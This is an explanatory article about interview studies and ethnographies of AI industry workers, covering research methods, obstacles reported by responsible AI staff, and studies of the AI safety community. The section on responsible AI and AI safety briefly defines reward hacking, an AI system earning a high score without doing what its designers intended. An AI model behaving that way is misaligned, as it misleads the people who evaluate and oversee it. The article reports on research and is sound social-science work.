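# Interview studies and ethnographies of people who work in the AI industry

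## What interview studies and ethnographies of AI workers are

Interview studies and ethnographies of AI workers are social research on the people who build, test, manage or govern AI systems in industry. Researchers in this field call these people practitioners. In an interview study, the researcher talks with a few dozen practitioners, usually one at a time for 30 to 90 minutes, and looks for patterns in their answers. In an ethnography, the researcher observes a group over a long period or takes part in its daily life. Sociologists and anthropologists developed both methods. The researchers who now use them to study AI companies include computer scientists, management scholars and, quite often, the companies' own employees.

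Much of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from material the companies publish, such as statements of principle, software toolkits, blog posts, and webinars. Readers can't tell from it whether staff act on it, or what happens when doing so would delay a product. Interviewers and ethnographers try to find this out from the staff.

### One study from question to publication

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) used a fairly typical process in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Three researchers at Stanford and one at Google wanted to know how technology companies put their ethical principles into practice and what gets in the way. They first spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics during 2022. They also compiled a list of potential interviewees, which grew to 85 people, and tried to vary it by position, background and type of company.

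University researchers normally need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves and monitors research on people, before they contact anyone. For *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a dissertation on how professionals see bias in AI, the university's board reviewed the recruitment messages, consent form and interview questions before recruitment started. Ali and colleagues also had IRB approval for their consent procedure. Some companies have their own boards. Microsoft's board approved *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a study of the company's staff. Other studies rely on less formal checks. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) mention no IRB in their methods section. All four researchers worked outside universities, at Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, and they had an industrial-organizational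 psychologist and practitioners from three organizations review their questions.

Recruitment is slow and relies heavily on personal contacts. Ali and colleagues wrote to people by email and social media, asked interviewees to suggest others (snowball sampling), and used LinkedIn's recommendations to find more people. They contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Most of the 25 worked, or had worked, on ethics at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without that focus, and the team included them to hear from the people ethics staff have to persuade. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people about AI systems for combating human trafficking. They found six through professional connections, five through referrals from other interviewees, and only three by searching on their own.

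Before the questions start, the interviewer explains the study and asks for consent. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) print the script they used in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They told participants that they could skip any question, that they could change or withdraw their answers until the transcript was anonymized, which would happen within 48 hours, and that they spoke for themselves and not necessarily for an employer. Some participants consent to an interview but not to a recording. Four of Ali and colleagues' 25 participants refused because the subject was sensitive and they saw a risk to their jobs, so the interviewer took detailed notes instead. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews, and several participants asked to check the written notes before the team used them.

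Nearly all the interviews in this literature are semi-structured, which means the interviewer works from a prepared list of questions but also pursues whatever comes up. Field and colleagues' list has 14 core questions with optional follow-ups. For one core question, the interviewer asks whether the participant's colleagues talk regularly about AI systems that could speed up AI research, and whether they are worried or excited. If they do talk about it, the interviewer can then ask whether they treat it as a thought experiment or as something their organization is planning for. The fixed questions let researchers compare participants, and the follow-ups let them learn about topics nobody had anticipated.

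After transcription, the researchers code the transcripts, which means labeling passages by theme. Field and colleagues, for instance, asked whether companies would release AI systems able to do AI research or keep them for internal use. The label "preserving competitive advantage" covered passages in 12 transcripts, "limited compute" covered passages in 10, and a label for security covered passages in six. All three were grouped under a broader theme, arguments for keeping such systems internal. Labels can come from the research questions, the transcripts, or both. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey and interview study of researchers in AI safety and ethics, the first author drafted a codebook (a list of labels and their meanings) from the research questions, two co-authors refined it by coding independently, and the whole team agreed on the final themes. A second coder helps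 check one person's reading of the material. Field and colleagues had no such check on their themes, because the first author developed the labels alone. For the figures that sort participants by opinion, they had an AI model, Claude, classify the transcripts.

Ali and colleagues alternated between transcripts and theory. They first looked for structural problems that participants described in their companies, then reread the material with decoupling in mind, a concept from the sociology of organizations. Decoupling is a gap between an organization's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended result. For example, a school has decoupled policy from practice if the principal announces a reform and teachers carry on as before.

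Ali and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Google, presented their paper in June 2023 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a main outlet for this kind of work. Researchers conceal participants' identities when they publish. Ali and colleagues changed the names of interviewees and companies, so a PhD student who had held AI ethics roles at several firms appears as "Kate". Field and colleagues identified participants by number and type of employer, and let them review their quotations. Readers of such papers get selected quotations and the researchers' interpretation of them, but seldom the transcripts. Field and colleagues promised to delete even the anonymized transcripts when the research was complete, which protects the participants but prevents anyone else from redoing the coding.

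### Ethnography, surveys and workshops

In an interview study, workers describe their work after the fact, whereas an ethnographer observes it as it happens. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), the first author spent 12 weeks as a member of a team developing a system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and joined its meetings and informal discussions. According to the paper, this method was chosen because such a team keeps revising its criteria for a good result and makes many of its judgements tacitly. An interview some months later might recover little of this, because people are poor at recounting decisions they barely noticed making.

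Observation can also change the research question. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve a technology organization's templates, checklists and audits. The researchers shadowed governance and project meetings, talked with developers one to one and held five semi-structured interviews. They found a more pressing problem, which was that many practitioners resisted engaging with these tools at all. A questionnaire about the quality of the checklists could easily have missed this resistance.

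Ethnography depends on sustained contact with a group, which doesn't have to happen in an office. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community through its online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recounts. Ali and colleagues also observed 40 hours of talks and webinars, but these were the field's public events, and the observation served mainly to prepare for the interviews.

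Surveys reach far more people than interviews but collect less detail from each. Researchers often run a survey after a round of interviews, to see how common the themes are. This order makes sense because a survey can only cover questions that researchers already know to ask. In *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 companies, promising not to link findings to any person, team or company. They then surveyed another 267 anonymously. The Microsoft study began with 22 interviews and then collected 1,534 survey responses.

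In a workshop, participants work on a task together. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a machine learning conference and split the audience into 13 groups of four to six. Each group got a description of an imaginary AI organization and discussed which practices might improve it. Workshops are good for collecting proposals and checking whether findings match the experience of people in the field. They provide less information about any real employer, and Rakova and colleagues describe their audience as "highly self-selected".

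### Responsible AI and AI safety

The studies cover two kinds of work that outsiders often confuse. Responsible AI (RAI) is company work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability of AI products, and on related harms. An RAI worker might test whether a hiring tool treats women and men alike, or write documentation for customers on what a model is unfit for. AI safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and they work in companies, universities and nonprofits.

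Responsible AI (RAI) and AI safety have different origins. Corporate RAI teams multiplied in the late 2010s, when public trust in technology companies was falling. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether AI with general abilities might threaten humanity's survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned this concern into a technical research agenda. Its five problems include reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, has strongly influenced the direction of AI safety.

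Responsible AI (RAI) work and AI safety research partly overlap, since both groups care about robustness and security, and some researchers count safety as a topic within RAI. But interviewers tend to ask RAI workers about life inside a company, such as managers, launch dates and performance reviews, while they have asked AI safety researchers more about their beliefs and community.

### The size and shape of the literature

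*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete count of this research, though it covers only the responsible AI side. It reviews 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind it reviews.

The researchers started from 45 papers they already knew. They then searched four computer science databases for abstracts that combined a word for the method (such as "interview" or "survey"), a word for the setting ("industry" or "company") and a word for the topic (such as "fairness", "harm" or "safety"). In broader databases such as PubMed and Web of Science, which often didn't allow long queries, they went through the first 300 results of each search and then searched the journals that appeared in those results. Finally, they followed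 citations from each paper to the works it cited and the works that cited it, until they found nothing new.

The corpus includes only peer-reviewed papers that report research with human participants and concern AI practices in industry. It excludes papers that only present a tool and studies that deal solely with academic researchers, public-sector developers or end users. It therefore leaves out research on AI safety researchers who work only at universities. The research team read all 161 papers without using generative AI. Two members annotated the papers and drafted themes, which the whole team then revised, much as interviewers do with transcripts.

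| Year of publication | Studies |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 | 11 |
| 2021 | 20 |
| 2022 | 21 |
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 49 |
| 2025, to August | 21 |

The early rows are approximate. Deng and colleagues give no figure for 2021, so the 20 is the total minus the other years. Their count for 2019 looks low, because the review discusses more than two studies from that year. The growth is still clear, because more than half of the studies appeared in 2023 and 2024.

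Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, with 27 participants on average. Surveys appear in 28 studies, with a mean of 201 respondents, partly because a few samples were very large. Workshops appear in 26 studies, with about 12 participants each, and 18 of those studies also included interviews. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches people do their ordinary work where they usually do it and asks them about it at the time. Two studies ran controlled experiments. The review does not count ethnographies separately, though it includes some and recommends more. Its conclusions, such as the finding that RAI work lacks organizational support, therefore rest mostly on what practitioners have told researchers.

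The participants are also concentrated in a few countries. About 80% of the studies (130) included people from the United States, 62 included people from the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe, and nine included people from Asia. Elsewhere in the review, Deng and colleagues give the American share as only 38%. They do not reconcile the two figures, but they describe a heavy tilt towards Western participants in both passages.

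The studies mostly leave out the companies and systems at the centre of current debate. Most concern predictive or traditional machine learning, such as models that score loan applicants, rather than generative AI. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are largely missing. Field and colleagues' interviews, conducted in August and September 2025, just after the review's cutoff, are a partial exception. Seven of their 25 participants worked at such companies and four had done so before, but most of the questions were about the automation of AI research and its risks, and few were about how the companies run. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places for future study because the pace and stakes there may produce organizational dynamics and accountability structures unlike those at established technology companies.

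## What responsible AI workers say blocks their work

Responsible AI workers seldom tell interviewers that colleagues oppose their goals. Ali and colleagues' participants mostly found product teams agreeable, and one, Kate, kept hearing that people were happy to help. But later, when helping would have taken time, teams kept their launch dates, and performance reviews gave no credit for raising a problem. Most of this account comes from five interview studies published between 2018 and 2023. Researchers have since extended it to more roles and to generative AI.

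### Problems that surface after launch

For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, Holstein and colleagues studied what product teams needed to build fairer systems. They spoke with six product managers for half an hour each, then held longer interviews with 29 practitioners about each stage of development, from data collection to repairs on a finished product. They also asked people to imagine reliving a past fairness problem with a magical oracle that could answer any question, so that people would also mention needs they assumed nobody could meet.

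Many of the needs were technical. Academic researchers had mostly treated training data as fixed and tried to correct the model, while practitioners usually tried to correct the data. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more data. Collecting it requires knowledge that a team may not have. One developer's image captioning software misidentified major celebrities from some countries, but the developer couldn't add pictures of Taiwanese celebrities without knowing what they looked like. Teams also often had no record of users' race or gender, so they couldn't compare how well a product worked for different groups.

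Other obstacles came from the companies. Teams often learned of serious problems from customer complaints or the press. One software engineer said a team finds out "if someone raises hell online". Interviewees contrasted this with security, where their teams searched for risks in advance. Most said their employers didn't generally reward fairness work, and many did it on their own time. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all".

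These participants were probably more motivated than average, because the researchers had sought out teams whose products had already received bad press for bias. Holstein and colleagues therefore describe their findings as barriers that even motivated practitioners meet. Most of these barriers arise only when a team looks for unfairness.

Rakova and colleagues found the same reactive pattern in late 2019 among people in a wider range of jobs, including law, human resources, policy and sales. Of their 26 interviewees from 19 organizations, 11 did their responsible AI work as volunteers outside their official role, and 14 worked on it alone. Disastrous media coverage was the most common reason for a company to act. Some practitioners therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company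 set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models about to go into use.

Rakova and colleagues sorted the practices they heard about into those already prevalent, those emerging in a few organizations, and those interviewees only hoped for. Helpful structures among the emerging practices include reviews shared among several teams, a route for taking concerns to management, internal review boards, and jobs that RAI workers can reshape as needs change. Formal structure didn't always help. In some interviewees' organizations, incentives were so rigid that people had little reason to deal with ethical conflicts they had identified. At the researchers' workshop, several groups asked for the power to veto an AI system regardless of any other consideration.

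### Ethics on the company's terms

Outside pressure also explains why many RAI jobs exist. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) combines fieldwork with interviews of 17 people at large technology companies with headquarters or sizeable offices in California. Nearly all of them named external pressure as a primary reason for their role. The paper calls them "ethics owners", because in corporate language the owner of a project is responsible for it across the organization. Their task was to bring criticism of the industry into the company and turn it into procedures the company could use.

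Metcalf and colleagues say this puts ethics at risk of being absorbed by three older industry commitments, which they call corporate logics. DataEthics.eu's *Ethics in Silicon Valley* defines two of them: meritocracy gives power to the people with the best skills and qualifications, and technological solutionism trusts technology to solve broad social problems. The third, market fundamentalism, usually means the belief that markets are the best guide to what people should do.

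Some of the interviews fit these three logics well. An ethics owner at a social media platform described his job as working against the assumption that product teams know best how to define and solve problems. That assumption is meritocracy applied to engineers. Another informant justified ethics in market terms, saying that it never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". A bias test suits all three logics, since engineers can build it, it is a technical fix, and it may prevent a costly scandal. Deciding not to build something suits none of them, yet several of Ali and colleagues' participants described ethical problems whose solution was to leave AI out of the feature.

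The ethics owners talked more about practical questions, such as which executive they should report to. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, someone said it was hard to get a measure of ethics into annual staff reviews. The three logics are the researchers' interpretation of such talk. They may explain why the obstacles persist, but they are harder to check than a missing budget or a late review.

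### Two kinds of decoupling

Ali and colleagues looked for the concrete obstacles beneath these logics and used the two forms of decoupling to describe what they found. A company might promise to test every hiring model for bias. If its teams skip the tests, there is a gap between policy and practice. If they run all the tests but rejected applicants are treated no more fairly than before, the gap is between means and ends. Means-ends decoupling is harder to detect because everyone is following the policy.

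Ali and colleagues draw on the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who argue that means-ends decoupling has become more common in modern organizations. When the public demands transparency, a company that ignores its own policy looks dishonest, so it has reason to carry the policy out whether or not it achieves anything. Bromley and Powell expect this kind of decoupling mainly where results are hard to measure, where staff champion a cause that came from outside, and where an organization faces conflicting demands. Ali and colleagues think it is likely in AI ethics for these reasons.

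Bromley and Powell also predict that organizations will keep such a cause separate from their main business. Ali and colleagues checked this on a small scale by writing to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an RAI team at their company. Six personal contacts can't prove much, but an interview with "Siva", a director at a large company, also fits the prediction. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticized the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

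The interviews give better evidence of a gap between policy and practice than of means-ends decoupling, in which a policy is followed but doesn't achieve its goal. Participants described teams that acknowledged advice and then ignored it, and reviews that came too late to change anything. The researchers had no data on how users fared when a team did take the advice, so their case for means-ends decoupling rests on theory and on participants' own difficulty in measuring results.

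Participants who lacked formal authority had to rely on persuasion. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs", adapting a term for people who try to establish a new practice in an organization by winning allies for it. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had influence on a team before he presented his results. Ayesha, a PhD student who had worked at several technology companies, had to keep following up with engineers, but not too often. The outcome depended heavily on who was on the other team, so similar problems could be handled very differently.

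### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

Ethics entrepreneurs met three main barriers, the first of which was the launch schedule. Responsible AI work, such as relabeling a faulty dataset, requires time and money that product managers control. Leaders set launch dates with investors in mind, and recommendations that threatened those dates met resistance. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a nonprofit, saw the teams as under pressure to ship rather than hostile. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it meant getting in the way of a launch.

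Late consultation made this worse. Teams often consulted RAI staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious objection meant rushed fixes or a delayed release. Participants reported better experiences when they joined at the design stage, and several wanted leaders to require early review. Some changed their vocabulary. Kate, for example, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This approach can work well when an ethical flaw is also a flaw in the product, but it gives a team no reason to act when the harmful version sells better.

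The second barrier was measurement. Technology companies base decisions on a few main metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, often called North Star metrics. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity unchecked than by slowing it down. He didn't see any evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it. Without such proof, the company kept pursuing engagement by default.

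Some ethics entrepreneurs responded by trying to invent metrics for fairness. Engineers then wanted to know whether to aim for a score of 80% or 85%, which neither law nor research had settled. Rakova and colleagues had heard similar complaints, and some of their interviewees considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than a lack of metrics. Widder (2024) goes further in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, arguing that model cards (standard documentation sheets for AI models) and similar tools make AI ethics look legitimate by making it technical, which pushes aside concerns that people draw from their own experience. RAI workers may therefore need numbers to get a hearing but weaken part of their case by supplying them.

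Frequent reorganizations, or "reorgs", were the third barrier. Many software companies rearrange teams often so they can change direction quickly. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out what people before him had already tried. Reorganizations disrupt any kind of work, but they particularly hurt staff who have no formal authority and so depend on personal relationships. An ethics entrepreneur may spend months winning over a manager and then have to start again with a new one.

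### Who carries the risk

All three barriers leave individuals to decide whether to speak up, so individuals also bear the risks of doing so. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He realized that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would be the one to find it and might have to become a whistleblower, with no protections. The company did not acknowledge how much stress this caused him, and he left. He told Ali and colleagues that ethics workers often have to advise a team to cancel a launch despite being too junior for such a decision.

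Many participants thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalized groups. Ayesha, a Black woman, said the colleagues most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves. She said she felt obliged to speak up when she saw something terrible happening, and that she had to respond diplomatically to hostile reactions. Several participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as a warning.

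People outside RAI roles also feel unable to act. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns and what they could do about them. Participants came from five continents, and some worked for nonprofits, contractors or firms outside the technology industry. They named their own concerns instead of being asked about a set principle such as fairness. Job insecurity and company incentives limited what engineers did, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues conclude that training people to recognize ethical problems is not enough, and that workers need help to build power, including collective power. Such concerns may be common. In a later survey by researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, more than half of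 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

It is less clear who does have the power. Ethics workers and engineers both tend to say that product managers do. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, asked product managers. Most saw themselves as upholding standards that senior managers had set, and in larger companies they often assumed that specialists were looking after ethics. One of them, "Peter", trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible before it reached the market. If engineers wait for product managers, and product managers wait for their superiors or the ethics team, a concern can reach no one whose job is to decide on it. Product managers have a motive to play down their influence, but their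 account fits what ethics workers say about lacking support from senior managers.

### Teams that work with generative AI

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* is also one of the larger studies of generative AI in this literature. With funding from Google, Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people who worked in product management, most of them in the United States, Britain or Canada. All participants used generative AI in their work or were building it into products.

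The most common difficulty was uncertainty about what responsible use looks like. About 77% of survey respondents said that they or their team lacked clarity about this, compared with 46% who lacked resources or tools and 37% who lacked incentives. Part of this uncertainty is specific to generative AI. Many companies build on a model that another company trained, and "Jack", an interviewee, complained that he couldn't see what was inside such models or what values had shaped them. The other difficulties also appear in earlier studies. "Jae" described a company where promotions depended on shipping products, so anyone who stopped a release without offering a way forward was blocking colleagues' careers.

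About 80% of respondents still reported at least one responsible practice, most often protecting data privacy (47%). Fewer reported audits (25%) or red teaming (14%), in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. An individual can decide to keep private data out of a chatbot, but an audit takes staff, time and management approval.

Smith and colleagues examined which workplace conditions were associated with which practices. Respondents whose organizations had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of reporting red teaming, and leadership commitment was associated with two to four times the odds of each practice. The paper's abstract describes the first figure as "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates it, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 3% of people without a policy did red teaming,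 14 times the odds would mean about 30% of people with one did, or ten times as many. The same respondents reported both the conditions and the practices at a single point in time, so the policies may not have caused the testing. Companies that care about responsible AI may do both. Clear incentives had no significant link with protecting privacy or with transparency practices, which suggests that people do the easier things without a reward.

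For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 red teamers from various organizations. They found that organizational resistance and inertia hampered the work, that vulnerable red teamers were marginalized, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. They propose testing throughout development, which resembles what ethics workers had been asking for with older kinds of AI.

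### What the 2026 review adds

More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, both early and recent, mention that companies often give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Teams are short of staff, especially designers, user researchers and policy specialists, and companies assign engineers to building models first. Responsible AI workers often have to fit a fairness evaluation into a product team's schedule and budget, which leaves time only for a superficial check.

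Startups struggle more with responsible AI than large technology companies do. People in small firms told researchers that they understood the importance of testing for bias or explaining a model's decisions, but they had to keep the company in business and had no dedicated team to do the work. Sloane and Zakrzewski's 2022 research on German startups is one of the studies behind this finding. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, it also found that ethical practices became established where staff treated them as a shared responsibility and made decisions as a group, as is customary in German companies. A company's size and money may therefore matter less where employees already have a say in decisions.

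Practitioners face obstacles besides a lack of organizational support. More than 120 papers report that practitioners, including people whose job is responsible AI, lack the necessary expertise. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. More than 100 papers describe guidance that is too abstract to apply. More staff and time wouldn't solve these problems unless companies also trained people.

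Deng and colleagues also report progress. In studies published before 2023, RAI work usually depended on individual advocates who improvised. Later studies describe dedicated RAI engineers, designers and policy analysts, established procedures for fairness testing, and internal audits. Good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets. Awareness has risen, including among practitioners one researcher interviewed in both 2020 and 2023. But people in the new roles still say they have far fewer staff than model development does, and some fear their work is becoming a box-ticking exercise.

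The figure of 120 papers needs to be read with care because it counts every paper that mentions the problem, whether one participant raised it or all of them did. Many participants also work on responsible AI, and people in almost any support function would say they lack staff and influence. Agreement between people with different interests is stronger evidence. Product managers benefit from shipping on time, yet they describe the same incentives that ethics workers complain about.

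### Findings that recur and findings that stand alone

The table shows which of the main interview studies report each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Studies |
|---|---|
| RAI work earns little or no reward | Holstein and colleagues; Metcalf and colleagues; Rakova and colleagues; Ali and colleagues; Smith and colleagues |
| Launch dates or revenue come first | Metcalf and colleagues; Rakova and colleagues; Ali and colleagues; Smith and colleagues |
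| Fairness or the effect of RAI work is hard to measure | Holstein and colleagues; Metcalf and colleagues; Rakova and colleagues; Ali and colleagues |
| Companies act mainly under outside pressure | Holstein and colleagues; Metcalf and colleagues; Rakova and colleagues |
| Responsibility is unclear | Metcalf and colleagues; Rakova and colleagues; Smith and colleagues |
| Acting on a concern carries personal risk | Rakova and colleagues; Widder and colleagues; Ali and colleagues |
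| Reorganizations break up working relationships | Ali and colleagues |
| Marginalized workers carry more of the risk | Ali and colleagues |
| Three corporate logics absorb ethics | Metcalf and colleagues |

The findings on rewards and deadlines have the strongest support, since they come from different research teams, different years and people in different jobs. The findings in the last three rows need more support. Several of Ali and colleagues' participants mentioned reorganizations, but the most detailed account comes from an intern who was at his company for three months. Ali and colleagues' finding about marginalized workers is based on what many of their 25 participants said, and a sample of that size is too small for comparing groups. A finding that appears in only one study may still be correct, because other interviewers may not have asked about it.

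### Ethics washing, or a function that is still young

Critics attribute these obstacles to ethics washing, meaning that companies never intended RAI work to succeed. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term for cases where ethics helps a company's reputation but doesn't bind its decisions. The company publishes its principles and values as public relations, and product plans and release dates determine what it does. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) adds that generative AI has intensified competition among large technology firms, and with it the conflict between responsible governance and commercial deployment.

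The interviews partly support the charge of ethics washing. Companies created ethics jobs under outside pressure and often gave them little authority, which Ali and colleagues suggest may reflect the role's symbolic purpose. But they reject ethics washing as too simple an account, because ethics entrepreneurs did sometimes get products changed. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also believed their organizations had moved past it. The studies amply document ethics washing if the term means any gap between principles and practice, but they can't establish whether executives intended to deceive, since most participants were too far down the hierarchy to know.

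A more charitable reading is that most new functions in a company start out weak and become established over time. Rakova and colleagues point out that corporate privacy, legal compliance and diversity work all went through a similar sequence, in which organizations published principles and created dedicated roles, and people then began to ask whether these had achieved results. Many of Ali and colleagues' participants saw privacy and security checks as a model for their own field. Formal roles and procedures have grown since 2023, as one would expect if this reading is right.

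The comparison with privacy is less reassuring than it seems, because laws supported privacy work. In each of four surveys, practitioners ranked privacy first among RAI concerns, which Deng and colleagues link to existing regulation. Privacy was also the most common practice among Smith and colleagues' respondents. RAI may need similar laws to gain similar standing, however long companies have had RAI teams. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take the work more seriously, though some worried that uniform rules could do harm.

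Even an established function can fail at its purpose. Deng and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who studied how American companies responded to anti-discrimination law. The companies built up personnel departments and procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good faith even where practices stayed the same. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in corporate privacy work. This is means-ends decoupling in a mature function, so we can't decide between the two readings from the growth of RAI departments alone.

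Better evidence would show how often responsible AI staff stop or change a product against the wishes of the team that built it. A few of Ali and colleagues' participants worked at companies that had begun to require an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. They mostly welcomed these requirements, but the study doesn't report how often a committee refused approval.

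## Studies of AI safety researchers and their community

Interviewers have mostly asked responsible AI workers what stops companies from acting on their advice. Social scientists who study AI safety researchers have been more interested in how a small group came to expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and why companies and governments began to listen. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Wang address these questions in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), which critics of the field regularly cite. People in or near the community have also interviewed its members, but usually about what AI will do and how to prevent the worst outcomes.

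### Epistemic community and epistemic culture

The paper combines the concepts of epistemic community and epistemic culture. The political scientist Peter Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals who have recognized expertise on a subject governments need advice about, and who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. He used the idea to explain, for example, how scientists helped get Mediterranean countries to cooperate against pollution. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina introduced the term "epistemic culture" for the practices and arrangements through which a field produces and checks its knowledge, and she showed how much these differ between particle physics and molecular biology. Molecular biologists share an epistemic culture, but most of them don't pursue a common policy, so they aren't an epistemic community.

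Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community more loosely, by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Their definition doesn't require recognized expertise, so they can apply the term without deciding whether AI safety researchers are experts whom governments should heed. In a talk described in ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory*, the speaker uses the theory to consider when policymakers should defer to researchers who think superintelligent AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The speaker argues that policymakers should assume these researchers are broadly correct, because a harm that large matters even at a modest probability.

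### What Ahmed and colleagues studied

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed large sums to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority. The money prompted a study of people working on AI safety, which Ahmed described in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed had met people from these circles for years as a graduate student at Berkeley and thought the money would extend their influence. To see who worked on AI safety, the team started with grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Some recipients were computer science professors who used a grant to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester and didn't look into the ideas behind the funding.

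The researchers then analyzed four "sites" where the community produces and spreads its ideas, one of which consists of web forums and career advice. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that newcomers came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy, and read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Today, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a page by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends running fellowships, events and university groups as a career in itself.

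Another site is forecasting, in which people estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. The estimates depend heavily on who is asked. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, cites a survey of 1,714 people whose median estimate for human-level AI was 2047, and a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median estimate of 154 people was 2031. The remaining sites are research papers, many of which circulate on forums without peer review, and prize competitions, in which a funder pays for the best work on a question it chooses.

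Ahmed's study is an ethnography only in a loose sense. Ahmed had known members of the community for years, but the study's four sites consist largely of material the community publishes, and Ahmed compared the work to writing a contemporary history. Members write forum posts for readers who may later hire or fund them. McLean chose interviews partly because people in AI safety share many of their opinions only in conversation, for instance over lunch.

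Ahmed has since moved closer to fieldwork. In a second project, the team studied the work practices of people in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. They asked these people what they did every day and how they knew they were making progress. Princeton CITP, a university center for technology policy, announced this project alongside the first. Luma's *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* announces further fieldwork by Ahmed on the utopias and dystopias that American AI engineers imagine.

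Long observation could help test claims about motives, which are hard to establish from texts. Gleiberman argues in *Effective Altruism* that leaders and funders of effective altruism use it as a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the aim of radically enhancing or surpassing human beings. A researcher who spent a year among effective altruists could at least find out how many hold transhumanist goals and how they discuss them in private.

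### The argument step by step

Ahmed and colleagues begin with the claim that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one epistemic community. These groups share forums, funders and reading lists, which supports the claim. McLean's interviews complicate it because they revealed more opposition to standard views than McLean had expected. But McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, so the interviews probably exaggerate the disagreement. All the interviewees also accepted to some degree that AI might pose an existential risk, and that belief may be enough to hold a community together.

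The next claim is that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Career advisers bring in students, the students write posts and papers, and the growing literature makes the danger look better established to the next group of students. The people who do the recruiting agree that it works. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by an employee of Coefficient Giving, a major funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says such efforts have had "large and predictable effects" on people now in AI safety. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, by another insider, warns that if everyone recruited others, nobody would be left to do the research.

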